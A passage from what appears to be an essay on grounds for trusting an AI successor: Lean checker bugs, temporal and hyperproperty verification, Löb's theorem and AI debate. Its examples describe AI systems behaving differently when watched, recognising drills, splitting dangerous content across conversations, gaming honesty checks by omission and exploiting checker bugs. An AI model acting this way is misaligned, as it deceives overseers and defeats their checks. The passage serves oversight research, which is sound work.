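The first two are themselves refutable claims, so an overseer who demands proofs still relies on unproved refutable claims, but fewer of them. Without proofs, every new program brings a new claim supported only by its own test record, whereas programs with proofs can all share one checker and one theory that many people have examined. If the proved claim is not refutable, the theory's consistency is not enough to guarantee that the claim is true.

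### Bugs in Lean's checker

The checker was the weak point in several 2026 incidents involving Lean, a widely used language for writing formal proofs. Lean's *kernel* is the program that checks these proofs. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

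In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models.

| Flaw in Lean | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| July: the kernel failed to check part of some definitions. | A week-old version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug. |
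| September: the kernel's answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions. | It rejected both known exploits. |
| September: the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not work out what type an expression had. | It accepted the false proof. |
| September: a counter could overflow and corrupt the memory. | It was unaffected, because it does not run on Lean's own software. |

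In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that independent checkers help much. At the end of July, he knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The September results were mixed. A second checker clearly helps, but two checkers can share a mistake, and a proof can exploit a different mistake in each.

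All three September bugs required specially constructed input, so they hardly matter to people who check their own work. They do matter to an overseer checking proofs from an untrusted source, such as a successor. Developers who train a successor to get its proofs accepted also reward it for exploiting bugs in the checker.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. As de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a certain set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could have hidden a mistake in the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To reduce the risk from compiler errors, the developers translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that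 the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect checker can still confirm a statement that nobody meant to make. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper deliberately replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

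Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its formal theorem but does not confirm the written argument. They also show that the problem of resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, as translation into Lean requires, can be arbitrarily high in the arithmetical hierarchy. So the claim that a formula means what the text meant is not, in general, one that a finite counterexample could refute.

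People can reduce this risk by reading the definitions, but that takes time. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, says that such code is important evidence, but that AI-written code needs to be tested first. Nobody had yet done these tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

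Overseers have a harder task than mathematicians because people agree far less about what counts as harmful advice than mathematicians do about what a prime number is.

### When the model leaves something out

A proof about a program applies only to a model of how the program runs. Necula and Lee left the processor's timing and cache out of their model because a complete description would have been too complex to trust. Their proofs show which parts of memory a program can use, but they would not rule out a program that reveals a secret through how long it takes to run.

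Kang and Kim point out that many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, but that someone has to compare the model with the real system for each deployment. An attacker will look for any difference between the two, and such a difference was the weakness in the Hugging Face incident.

### Verified software and AI-written proofs

Programmers had proved substantial software correct long before AI systems could help. Kang and Kim cite two examples from 2009. Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and Xavier Leroy verified a compiler. These proofs took specialists great effort to construct.

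AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the proof checker con-leche and its proof of consistency under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. According to de Moura, con-leche uses about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It checks the library's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. So an AI system can write a fast, useful program and prove an important property of it. But a proof checker is unusually well suited to this, because "never accepts a contradiction" is a precise requirement.

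Tools for ordinary programs are also improving. Lean 4.34.0 has an experimental feature that lets programmers write an invariant next to a loop. In one example from The Lean Language Reference, a loop adds up even numbers, and the invariant is that the running total is even. A condition generator then works out what is left to prove, much like the one from 1996. AI systems that write proofs can also find mistakes in existing code. The Decoder reports that Leanstral 1.5, a model from the French company Mistral, found five previously unknown bugs in 57 open-source projects.

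However, checking may not always take little computation. The proofs for the packet filters were only about three times as long as the programs, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says that the current way of using independent checkers does not scale to projects of this size.

### Neural networks and "guaranteed safe AI"

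The hardest component to verify is usually the neural network. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying one simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These are worst-case results, so some networks may be much easier to verify. But an overseer also needs a formal definition of the property being verified, and most of what people want from a language model has no such definition.

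Engineers can avoid part of this problem by verifying the software around the network. The refund gate stays within its budget whatever the network requests, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the network itself. This works for rules about money, files or network connections, which a small program can enforce. It doesn't help with a rule against misleading customers, because the gate cannot check whether a message is misleading.

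*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal definition of safety and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. The proposal depends heavily on the model and the definition, the two parts of the trusted base that no proof checker can test.

Großmann doubts that any such approach can provide a general solution. People disagree about what they want from AI, and their views change, partly because of AI. Systems that are safe individually can also cause harm when they interact. Großmann still accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. Kang and Kim claim no more than this for proofs, which they think move the risk to the four places in the trusted base rather than remove it.

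The two positions are therefore compatible for something like the refund gate, but they conflict when safety depends on facts that nobody has yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system helping a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work may be harmless according to everything known today but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. A proof could establish that the system never sends a design to a laboratory without approval, but not that the design is harmless, because the proof's model of the world would not include the pathogen.

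## Safety properties that no single finite run refutes

Tests, monitors and proofs all need a stated property, and many properties people want from a successor can fail without any single finite run showing the failure. For example, no log of a running system can disprove the claim that humans could always still correct it. In most such cases the overseer can instead demand a similar claim that a finite run could refute, though this claim is usually stricter than the original or covers less.

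### Four patterns over time

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, sort requirements by how often something good has to happen. Take a check that a monitor can apply to everything recorded so far, such as "the latest backup is less than a day old". There are four basic ways to turn it into a requirement on an endless run:

- The backup is always up to date (Π₁).
- The backup is up to date at least once (Σ₁).
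- The backup is up to date again and again, without end (Π₂).
- From some point on, the backup is always up to date (Σ₂).

The claim that the backup is up to date again and again is false only if, from some point on, the backup is never up to date. An overseer can't refute a claim of endless repetition with a finite run, because no finite run can show that something has stopped for good.

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) describes the Π₂ and Σ₂ patterns as infinite combinations of simpler ones. "The system eventually obeys every stop order" means it eventually obeys order 1, and order 2, and so on. A finite run can confirm each part but refute none. "The errors eventually stop" means there are none after day 1, or none after day 2, and so on. An error on day 10 refutes the first nine options, but infinitely many remain.

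The table applies this to requirements on a successor. It also includes requirements that fit none of the four patterns, because they compare several runs or concern possibilities or values.

| Requirement | Logical form | Why one finite run does not refute it | Nearest refutable claim | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It eventually obeys every stop order. | Π₂ | It may still obey. | It obeys within 35 seconds. | systems that are slower but reliable |
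| It never stops making backups for good. | Π₂ | The next backup may still come. | It never goes a day without a backup. | systems with harmless gaps |
| After some point it makes no more serious errors. | Σ₂ | That point may lie ahead. | It makes none after a named date. | systems that improve a little later |
| Its replies do not depend on a secret. | Π₁, over pairs of runs | Each reply may be acceptable by itself. | The claim itself, since two runs can refute it. | nothing |
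| Every reply that is possible with one secret is possible with any other. | Π₂ | A missing reply may still turn up. | With the same random choices, the replies are identical. | systems that vary their replies harmlessly |
| Humans could always still correct it. | Π₂ | An unused option leaves no record. | Every attempt to correct it works within a minute. | times when nobody tries |
| It would shut down if it lost contact with its operators. | depends on the chosen check | It may never lose contact. | A copy shuts down in every simulated loss of contact. | differences between simulation and reality |
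| It is honest. | none until someone chooses a check | People do not agree on what counts as a violation. | Every figure in its summaries appears in the source. | protection against misleading selection |

### Deadlines

A promise about the future becomes refutable when it has a deadline. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Model output should also stop if Control Room itself goes down.

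A system that obeys every order within 35 seconds also obeys every order eventually, so the overseer loses no protection by requiring the deadline. However, the overseer has to reject a system that sometimes takes 40 seconds, even if it always obeys. Some systems obey every order but eventually exceed any fixed deadline, such as one that takes one second to obey its first order, two seconds to obey its second, and so on.

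A claim that the system always meets a deadline also has to specify the deadline. "There is some deadline that the system always meets" has the Σ₂ form, and no finite run refutes it, because a longer deadline might still hold.

The substitute has little downside for stop orders, since a promise to stop that allows a delay of a century is useless anyway. The downside is larger for open-ended work. Suppose a successor is looking for a cure for a disease and would find one in eleven years. If the overseer demands a cure within ten, the successor will miss the deadline, and the overseer may end the project a year before it would have succeeded. Discounting later results, which made it possible to compare plans by refutable claims, has a similar downside.

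### Named dates and limits on errors

Developers often release a system that still makes mistakes and expect it to improve. No monitor can settle whether its serious errors will eventually stop, just as none can settle the rule that recovery occurs only finitely often. Peled and Havelund, in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, note that for some properties, whether a run is correct does not depend on any finite part at its start. Eventual freedom from serious errors is one of these properties, so replacing the first thousand years of a run with different events would not change whether the run satisfies it.

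The claim "It makes no serious errors after 1 January 2028" is refutable, and it implies that the errors eventually stop. But the date has to stay fixed. If the developer responds to an error in February by promising no serious errors from June, and to an error in July by promising none from December, each promise is refutable, but the policy as a whole amounts to claiming that the errors will stop some day, which no finite run can refute.

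A limit on the total number of errors also works and needs no date. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes this type of requirement as one that fails only finitely many times. "At most ten serious errors ever" sets a definite number, so the eleventh serious error refutes it. Such a limit suits a system that learns from rare events, because nobody may know when those events will occur. It is a poor choice if one error could be catastrophic.

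The claim that errors eventually stop is Σ₂ when it covers one deployment. Extending it to every possible deployment makes it Π₃, because it then has the form "for every deployment, there is a date after which, at every time, there are no errors". If the claim is instead that a single date holds for all deployments, it is Σ₂ again, and naming that date makes it refutable.

### Requirements that compare runs

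Suppose a bank's assistant can read a confidential file about a planned merger, but its replies to the public must not depend on what the file contains. A customer asks whether the bank's shares are a good buy. The bank allows the assistant either to decline to answer or to give a standard description of the shares. But if the assistant declines only when the merger is going ahead, customers can work out what is in the file. Each reply is allowed by itself, so a monitor that examines one conversation at a time can't detect the leak.

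*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a general theory of such requirements. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties: any violation shows up in a finite set of finite runs, and extending those runs or adding others cannot repair it. Two runs are enough to show a violation of the bank's rule if they have the same public inputs but different files, and the public sees different replies.

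A pair of finite runs can serve as a finite counterexample. If a mechanical check can compare the runs, "the replies never depend on the file" is therefore a refutable claim, and an overseer who trusts only refutable claims may accept it. A tester can look for a counterexample by asking the same question twice with different files. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that if some fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation, the requirement becomes an ordinary safety property of that many copies run side by side. A monitor could therefore watch two copies of the assistant at once, using roughly twice the computation.

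The same method applies to the claim that a successor behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to either ask for permission or buy directly when an item costs less than $50. A tester gives it the same order twice, once with a notice that staff will review its work and once with a notice that nobody will. If it asks for permission only when told of a review, the two runs together refute the claim.

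The tester has to record both runs, so the agent is watched in both. The comparison only shows how the agent responds to the signs of being watched that the tester thought to change. The agent may rely on other signs, such as a customer's name that sounds invented.

Some violations can be detected only by looking at more than two runs together. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output every share, even across separate runs. An AI system could similarly reveal a dangerous procedure in ten parts, one per conversation, with each part harmless alone. Detecting this requires all ten conversations, so a monitor that keeps no record of past conversations would miss it.

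### When harmless randomness is allowed

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies may differ for reasons unrelated to a secret. A tester who controls the random choices can use the same ones in both runs. Otherwise, the tester can compare how often each reply occurs, but this gives statistical evidence rather than a refutation.

A more permissive requirement is that any reply the public could see with one file is also possible with any other. A precise version, which security researchers call *generalized noninterference*, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. No finite set of runs refutes this, because a third run missing from the tester's records may not have happened yet, unless the system has so few possible random choices that the tester can try them all.

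The permissive requirement also allows some leaks. Suppose the assistant declines to answer 99 per cent of the time when the merger is going ahead and 1 per cent of the time when it is not. Both replies are possible in both cases, so the requirement holds, but customers can still make a good guess about the merger from the reply they get.

In *A Temporal Logic of Security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) rank hyperproperties by their quantifiers, much as logicians rank claims. The strict rule is Π₁ because it is about every pair of runs, while generalized noninterference is Π₂ because it begins "for every two runs there is a third". They knew of no security policy above Π₂. But their quantifiers range over whole runs, which may be endless, whereas those in the arithmetical hierarchy range over finite cases. "Every run eventually obeys every stop order" is Π₁ in their ranking, although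 no finite run refutes it. A Π₁ label from the security literature therefore does not guarantee that a finite counterexample could refute the claim.

Permissive secrecy can also be lost when one system replaces another. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without any rule for which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A replacement that always outputs the secret bit does nothing that the old program could not have done, yet it reveals the secret. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a successor preserves permissive secrecy just because it only does things its predecessor might have done. Such a successor does still meet any requirement its predecessor met on individual runs, and any that a finite set of runs can refute, because removing possible runs cannot create a violation of these requirements.

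Finitely many runs can't refute a claim about an average over all runs either. If a service promises an average response time of under a second, a thousand slow responses do not refute the promise, because enough fast ones could still bring the average down. Clarkson and Schneider note that limiting every response time instead gives a safety property, but the provider then breaks the promise with a single slow response.

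### Whether humans could still correct it

People who worry about losing control of AI want to remain able to correct or stop it. If the overseer has the successor's code, the claim that humans can always correct it has the Π₂ form: for every situation the successor can reach, there is some possible continuation in which humans correct it. Logs of the successor's runs are less informative than its code, because a log of a run in which nobody tried to correct it does not show whether they could have.

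Running the system many times does not solve this. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) studies monitors that combine the records of several runs to check *branching-time properties*, which concern what a system could do next as well as what it does. It proves that no finite set of runs can refute a claim of the form "the system can do X". Here is how the argument applies to a successor that cannot accept corrections.

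1. Imagine that a monitor correctly rejects this successor after seeing some finite set of its runs.
2. Build a second system that can do everything the successor can do, and can also accept a correction at the start.
3. The second system can produce the same set of runs, if nobody happens to correct it.
4. The monitor would then reject the second system too, which would be a mistake.

Claims about what a system *cannot* do are easier to refute. Suppose a company requires that its purchasing agent never be in a position both to add a supplier and to approve a payment. If the agent adds a supplier at the start of one run and approves a payment at the start of another, the two runs together refute the claim that it meets this requirement.

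Combining runs is harder if the agent has to log in first, because the login might randomly assign it one of two roles, each allowing only one of the actions. The two runs would look the same as before, even though the agent never had both powers at once. Achilleos and colleagues show that combining runs in this way is sound only if the earlier steps always lead to equivalent states. A large AI system with hidden memory or random choices may not meet this condition. Because a monitor only observes the agent, it may also take a long time to see the second behaviour.

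Even a complete list of a system's possible runs may not show whether humans can correct it. Suppose two successors, Ash and Birch, each start a job and then either accept a correction or finish without one. After Ash starts, both outcomes are still possible. Birch secretly tosses a coin as it starts, which leaves only one outcome possible. Both systems have the same two possible runs, "start, accept correction" and "start, finish". But once the job has started, humans can always correct Ash, while they can correct Birch only half the time. Achilleos and colleagues use a pair of systems like this to explain why branching-time properties differ from requirements on sets of runs.

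If the log also records when people try to make a correction, Birch will sooner or later ignore an attempt. We could instead claim that "every attempt to correct the successor works within a minute", which one failed attempt would refute. However, if nobody ever presses the stop button, this claim is true even if someone has cut the wire. Regular drills help, but they only test the button while they run, and a successor that recognises a drill could leave the button connected only during drills.

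The overseer can also prohibit the known ways of losing control. For example, a single finite run could refute the claim that the successor never changes the stop mechanism or the operators' passwords. But that claim does not cover a successor that persuades the operators never to stop it, or one that a hospital depends on so heavily that switching it off would kill patients.

### Situations that never arise

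An overseer may want to know what a successor would do in a situation that nobody expects to occur, for example whether it would shut down if it lost contact with its operators. A finite run could refute the claim "Whenever it loses contact, it shuts down within a minute", but if contact never fails, the claim is true of every successor, including one that would have kept running.

Software is easier to test than people because a tester can cut off a copy of the successor and see what it does. The tester can mechanically check whether the program, given a particular input, shuts down within a thousand steps, even if that input never occurs in real use. A claim that the program passes this check for every input is therefore refutable, and it covers situations that will never arise. A tester can also restore a saved copy, change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a human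 employee.

Some claims describe situations that are hard to reproduce in a test. Suppose the claim is that the successor would not seize power if it had the chance. A tester can give a copy a fictional government to run or a simulated network to break into, but not a real chance to seize power. If the copy behaves well, it may have recognised the simulation. If it behaves badly, its developer can argue that it was playing a game and would have acted differently in a real situation. So even an apparent counterexample may not refute the claim, unless both sides agreed beforehand that bad behaviour in this simulation would do so.

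Other questions, such as whether the successor would have reported a fault if the report had embarrassed its developer, don't specify what the tester should change. The tester could invent an angry manager, a falling share price or a lawsuit, and the successor might report the fault in one case and hide it in another. The claim has a definite logical form only after someone chooses which cases count.

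### Goals, honesty and benefit

Claims that the successor is honest, has good goals or benefits people do not belong to any class of the arithmetical hierarchy as they stand, because there is no agreed mechanical check for these qualities. The class would depend on the check chosen. The claim of honesty is Π₁ if honesty means never stating anything that a certain database marks as false, and Π₂ if it means eventually correcting every false statement.

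Großmann argues that bad results do not refute the claim that a system is *aligned*, meaning that it acts in accordance with what people intend or value, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident. A misaligned system may also happen to cause no harm. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might well have counted as aligned by the standards and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging the system by results would make it misaligned in retrospect.

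Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Alignment likewise needs a target fixed in advance, because almost any harm can count as unintended if people decide afterwards what they intended. A refutable claim also needs its check fixed in advance. If the overseer chooses the check after seeing the run, nobody can say beforehand what would refute the claim.

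Specifying the check requires contested judgments. Großmann cites work on removing bias from the word associations that a language system learns. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they regarded only the former as a harmful stereotype. People have to decide which links to remove before a program can apply the list.

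A successor can also pass a check while defeating its purpose. Suppose a successor summarises drug trials for doctors, and the overseer tests the summaries for honesty by checking that every figure in them appears in the trial report. The successor writes that 60 of the 100 patients who took the drug recovered, but leaves out that 60 of the 100 patients who took a placebo recovered too. The summary passes, but doctors will think that the drug works. If the overseer also required the placebo result, the successor might put it in a footnote that doctors are unlikely to read.

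The overseer is right to believe that every figure appears in the report, but would be wrong to conclude from this that the summaries are honest. This mistake becomes more likely when developers train a successor to pass the check. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training a model harder on a substitute measure first improved its performance on the measure the researchers cared about, and later made it worse. If a check serves its purpose early in training, that is therefore weak evidence that it will still do so after more training.

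### Is the limit too narrow?

One objection is that trusting only refutable claims leaves out the most important parts of alignment. People want a successor that is honest, has good goals and remains open to correction, but no finite counterexample could refute a claim that it has any of these properties. Refutable substitutes are also weakest for these properties. Meeting a deadline implies keeping the open-ended promise it replaces, but accurate figures do not imply honesty, and a record of successful drills does not imply that humans could always intervene. A more capable successor is also likely to find more ways to pass a check without serving the check's purpose.

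The opposite response is that refutable claims cover the most urgent harms. "The successor never launches a missile", "it never releases a pathogen" and "it never copies itself to an outside server" are all refutable if a mechanical check can recognise the event. If such claims hold, people will still be around to discover that a summary misled them and to replace the system that wrote it. On this view, an overseer needs firm assurance only about irreversible harm and can deal with other problems as they appear.

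This is a good reason to put specific prohibitions first, but it works only for harms that someone has thought to list. The general rule "the successor never does anything irreversible" is not refutable, even though it is worded as a prohibition. It means that for every action there is some way to undo it, which is a Π₂ claim. Engineers who have failed for a year to restore a poisoned lake may still succeed with a method that nobody has tried. Some irreversible changes also consist of individually harmless steps, so there may be no single event to prohibit. For example, a city might let a successor run its water supply, then its hospitals and then its courts, and find after twenty years that nobody remembers how to do without it.

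A further objection is that a system that does nothing satisfies every pure prohibition. Manna and Pnueli note that a program can prevent two processes from being in a protected section of code at the same time by never letting any process in, but such a program is useless. They recommend using their classes of properties as a checklist, so that people writing requirements also consider what the system must achieve.

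The objection applies only to prohibitions. An idle system fails other refutable claims, such as "The successor delivers the report by Friday." Deadlines are also necessary for safety when inaction is dangerous, as it is for a system that cools a nuclear reactor. An overseer who accepts only refutable claims can therefore require the successor to keep the reactor below a certain temperature and to deliver its report on time. But a nonsensical report could also meet the deadline. To judge the report's quality, the overseer needs either a check that captures what makes a report good or some other reason to trust the successor's work.

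## Other grounds for trusting a successor

An overseer who trusts only refutable claims still has no reason to believe that a successor is honest or that its report is good. Other approaches try to provide such reasons. Some replace proof with probability, and some restrict the successor's actions instead of the overseer's beliefs. Others have AI systems argue before a judge, and still others rely on the successor's past work.

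### Why Löb's theorem does not bind agents that use probabilities

A consistent theory T with enough arithmetic cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Stuart Armstrong showed in 2013 that a consistent agent can prove the matching statement about probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and knows roughly what those probabilities are. It has disproved 0 = 1, so it knows that it gives this sentence less than a 1 per cent chance. It can therefore prove "if I give 0 = 1 at least a 90 per cent chance, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove 0 = 1, so the theorem fails for a consistent agent of this kind.

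The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for an agent that reasons with probabilities, at the step where T proves that its own proof exists. Such an agent may give a sentence at least a 90 per cent chance but know only that the figure is above 89.9 per cent, or 89.99 per cent. The theorem's proof needs the same figure before and after this step, so even a tiny loss of precision makes the proof fail.

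This removes an obstacle but doesn't give the agent a reason to trust anyone. An early scheme by Paul Christiano and others let probabilities describe themselves in this approximate way, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that it was subject to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent is certain that a later one will press the button.

### Agents that see no reason to change their successors

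Demski and colleagues published positive results in 2025. They define a predecessor as trusting a successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor when given the chance. The two are usually the same agent at different times.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that follows one of the standard theories refuses to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite its later self. An updateless agent pays on heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

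The table shows three theorems, each of which concludes that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

| How the agent chooses | Main assumptions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses its responses to all situations at once. | Only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does. | The predecessor has already worked out everything the successor will do. |
| It chooses each response separately. | As above, and if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its responses. | The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its choices fit together. |
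| It chooses each response separately and knows its later rule, but not its later choices. | Each modification changes one response, separate choices agree with the best joint choice, and the agent can judge how good its best choice will be before finding it. | The last assumption is very strong. |

The second theorem needs its extra assumption because an agent that makes its choices separately can do worse than one that makes them together. Suppose an agent must twice press either a red or a green button, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If at each press it expects the other to be red, it presses red both times and earns $5. It would earn $10 if it could rewrite itself to choose both presses together.

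The third theorem comes closest to describing a predecessor with a smarter successor. But Demski and colleagues call all their results sketches, and they compare this theorem's last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

These theorems don't restrict the logical form of the agent's goal. The agent could value honesty, or obedience to every stop order, as long as it can estimate how much of either to expect. However, an agent with a harmful goal would also keep its successors unchanged, so a human overseer needs further grounds for thinking that the successor's choices are good by human standards. Demski and colleagues list providing such grounds as an application they hope for but have not achieved.

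### Trusting one's own later conclusions

A realistic agent also cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models such an agent as a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the agent's probability for that sentence. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

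We would like such an agent to accept its later judgement. If it learns that it will later give a sentence more than an 80 per cent chance of being true, it should give that sentence at least about 80 per cent now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this rule cannot hold exactly. One counterexample is the sentence "Later, I will give this sentence less than an 80 per cent chance." An agent that learns it will later give this sentence more than 80 per cent can conclude that the sentence is false, and should give it almost no chance now.

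The remedy is to blur the information. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most 80 per cent and 1 if it is at least 81 per cent, and let w rise steadily in between. Write 1(φ) for the number that is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. The self-trust theorem then states that, in the long run,

E(1(φ) · w) ≳ 0.8 · E(w),

where E is what the agent expects now and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". Roughly, in the cases where its later self will be more than 80 per cent confident, the agent already expects to be right at least 80 per cent of the time.

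Here φ can have any logical form, so the theorem covers sentences such as "this program eventually obeys every stop order". But it describes what the agent expects rather than what is true. Some programs run forever even though the agent's axioms cannot prove it, and a logical inductor never quite rules out that such a program will stop. Even here, the agent does best on claims with a deadline. Over a long list of such programs, it learns not to expect them to stop within any time limit that a computer can calculate.

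The theorem also concerns an agent's trust in its own future, not in a successor of a different design. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. An overseer who hands over a power grid only once cannot wait for errors to shrink over an endless series of handovers. Demski and colleagues point out a further problem for updateless agents, which act on their earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

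*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests another possibility, an estimator that revises its figures in response to arguments weaker than proofs. It might lower its estimate of a risk after learning that a good argument for doing so exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet knows how to build such an estimator.

### Letting the successor think but not act

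Weaver suggests allowing a successor to prove theorems but not to act, which restricts the successor's actions instead of the overseer's beliefs. If the successor is a rewritten version of the same machine, the restriction could limit which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

The predecessor still needs a way to act on a report that some sentence A has a proof. Weaver adds the term "assertible" to the theory, meaning that a sentence has a perfect justification. The theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so Löb's theorem does not apply. Weaver then changes the conditions for acting so that "A is assertible" permits any action that A would permit.

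The machine can now use its assistant's result without rechecking the proof. It can also act when it knows that each of the claims A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof but cannot prove in one step that they are all true. Simpler remedies had failed in this case.

Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. This covers claims at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Consistent axioms are not enough to guarantee this. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is, including false refutable claims. An overseer who uses Weaver's method to accept more kinds of claim must therefore start with more confidence in the axioms.

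The method suits a successor whose work consists of theorems. Most advisers offer plans that someone has to carry out. If a successor recommends a new drug and a doctor prescribes it, the patient is no safer just because the successor only gave advice, and the doctor still has to decide whether to believe the recommendation.

### How a debate can settle more than a counterexample can

In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim before a less capable judge. The judge only has to decide the last point in dispute.

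No finite run can refute the Π₂ claim that a system eventually obeys every stop order, but there are two ways to test it.

1. The critic names a stop order, say one that arrives in the middle of a backup.
2. The defender names a number of steps within which the system obeys it, say 4,000.

The judge then runs the system on that order for 4,000 steps. If the claim is true, the defender can answer every order with a number that works. If it is false, there is some order the system never obeys, and the critic can name it, so that any number the defender gives will fail. The critic's move corresponds to "for every" and the defender's to "for some", so a claim that alternates between the two more times needs a longer debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same alternation in its definition of a valid debate, in which the honest side can force the right outcome whatever the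 other side does.

Winning a debate is weaker evidence than a counterexample. If the system ignores the order for 4,000 steps, it may still obey at step 5,000, in which case the defender chose too small a number. If it obeys in time, the critic may have overlooked a worse order. The judge has to assume both sides play well. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic, since it requires two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth.

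The mathematical result behind debate is also about finite problems. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle exactly the yes-or-no questions in the class PSPACE, which a computer can answer using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. Each move in the debate has a limited length, so "every" and "some" range over finitely many cases. The result doesn't cover claims in the arithmetical hierarchy where they range over infinitely many.

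Debate lets an overseer rely on a human judgement as the last step instead of a mechanical check. The drug-trial summary that leaves out the placebo result passes a check of its figures, but a critic can point to the omission, and a doctor can then see at once that the summary is misleading. Debate could therefore help with honesty, where refutable substitutes for it are weakest, if a critic notices the fault and the judge understands it.

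### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate over a large code change might go. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author of the change traces the function, the critic disputes a single call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version, and the judge only has to look up the version number.

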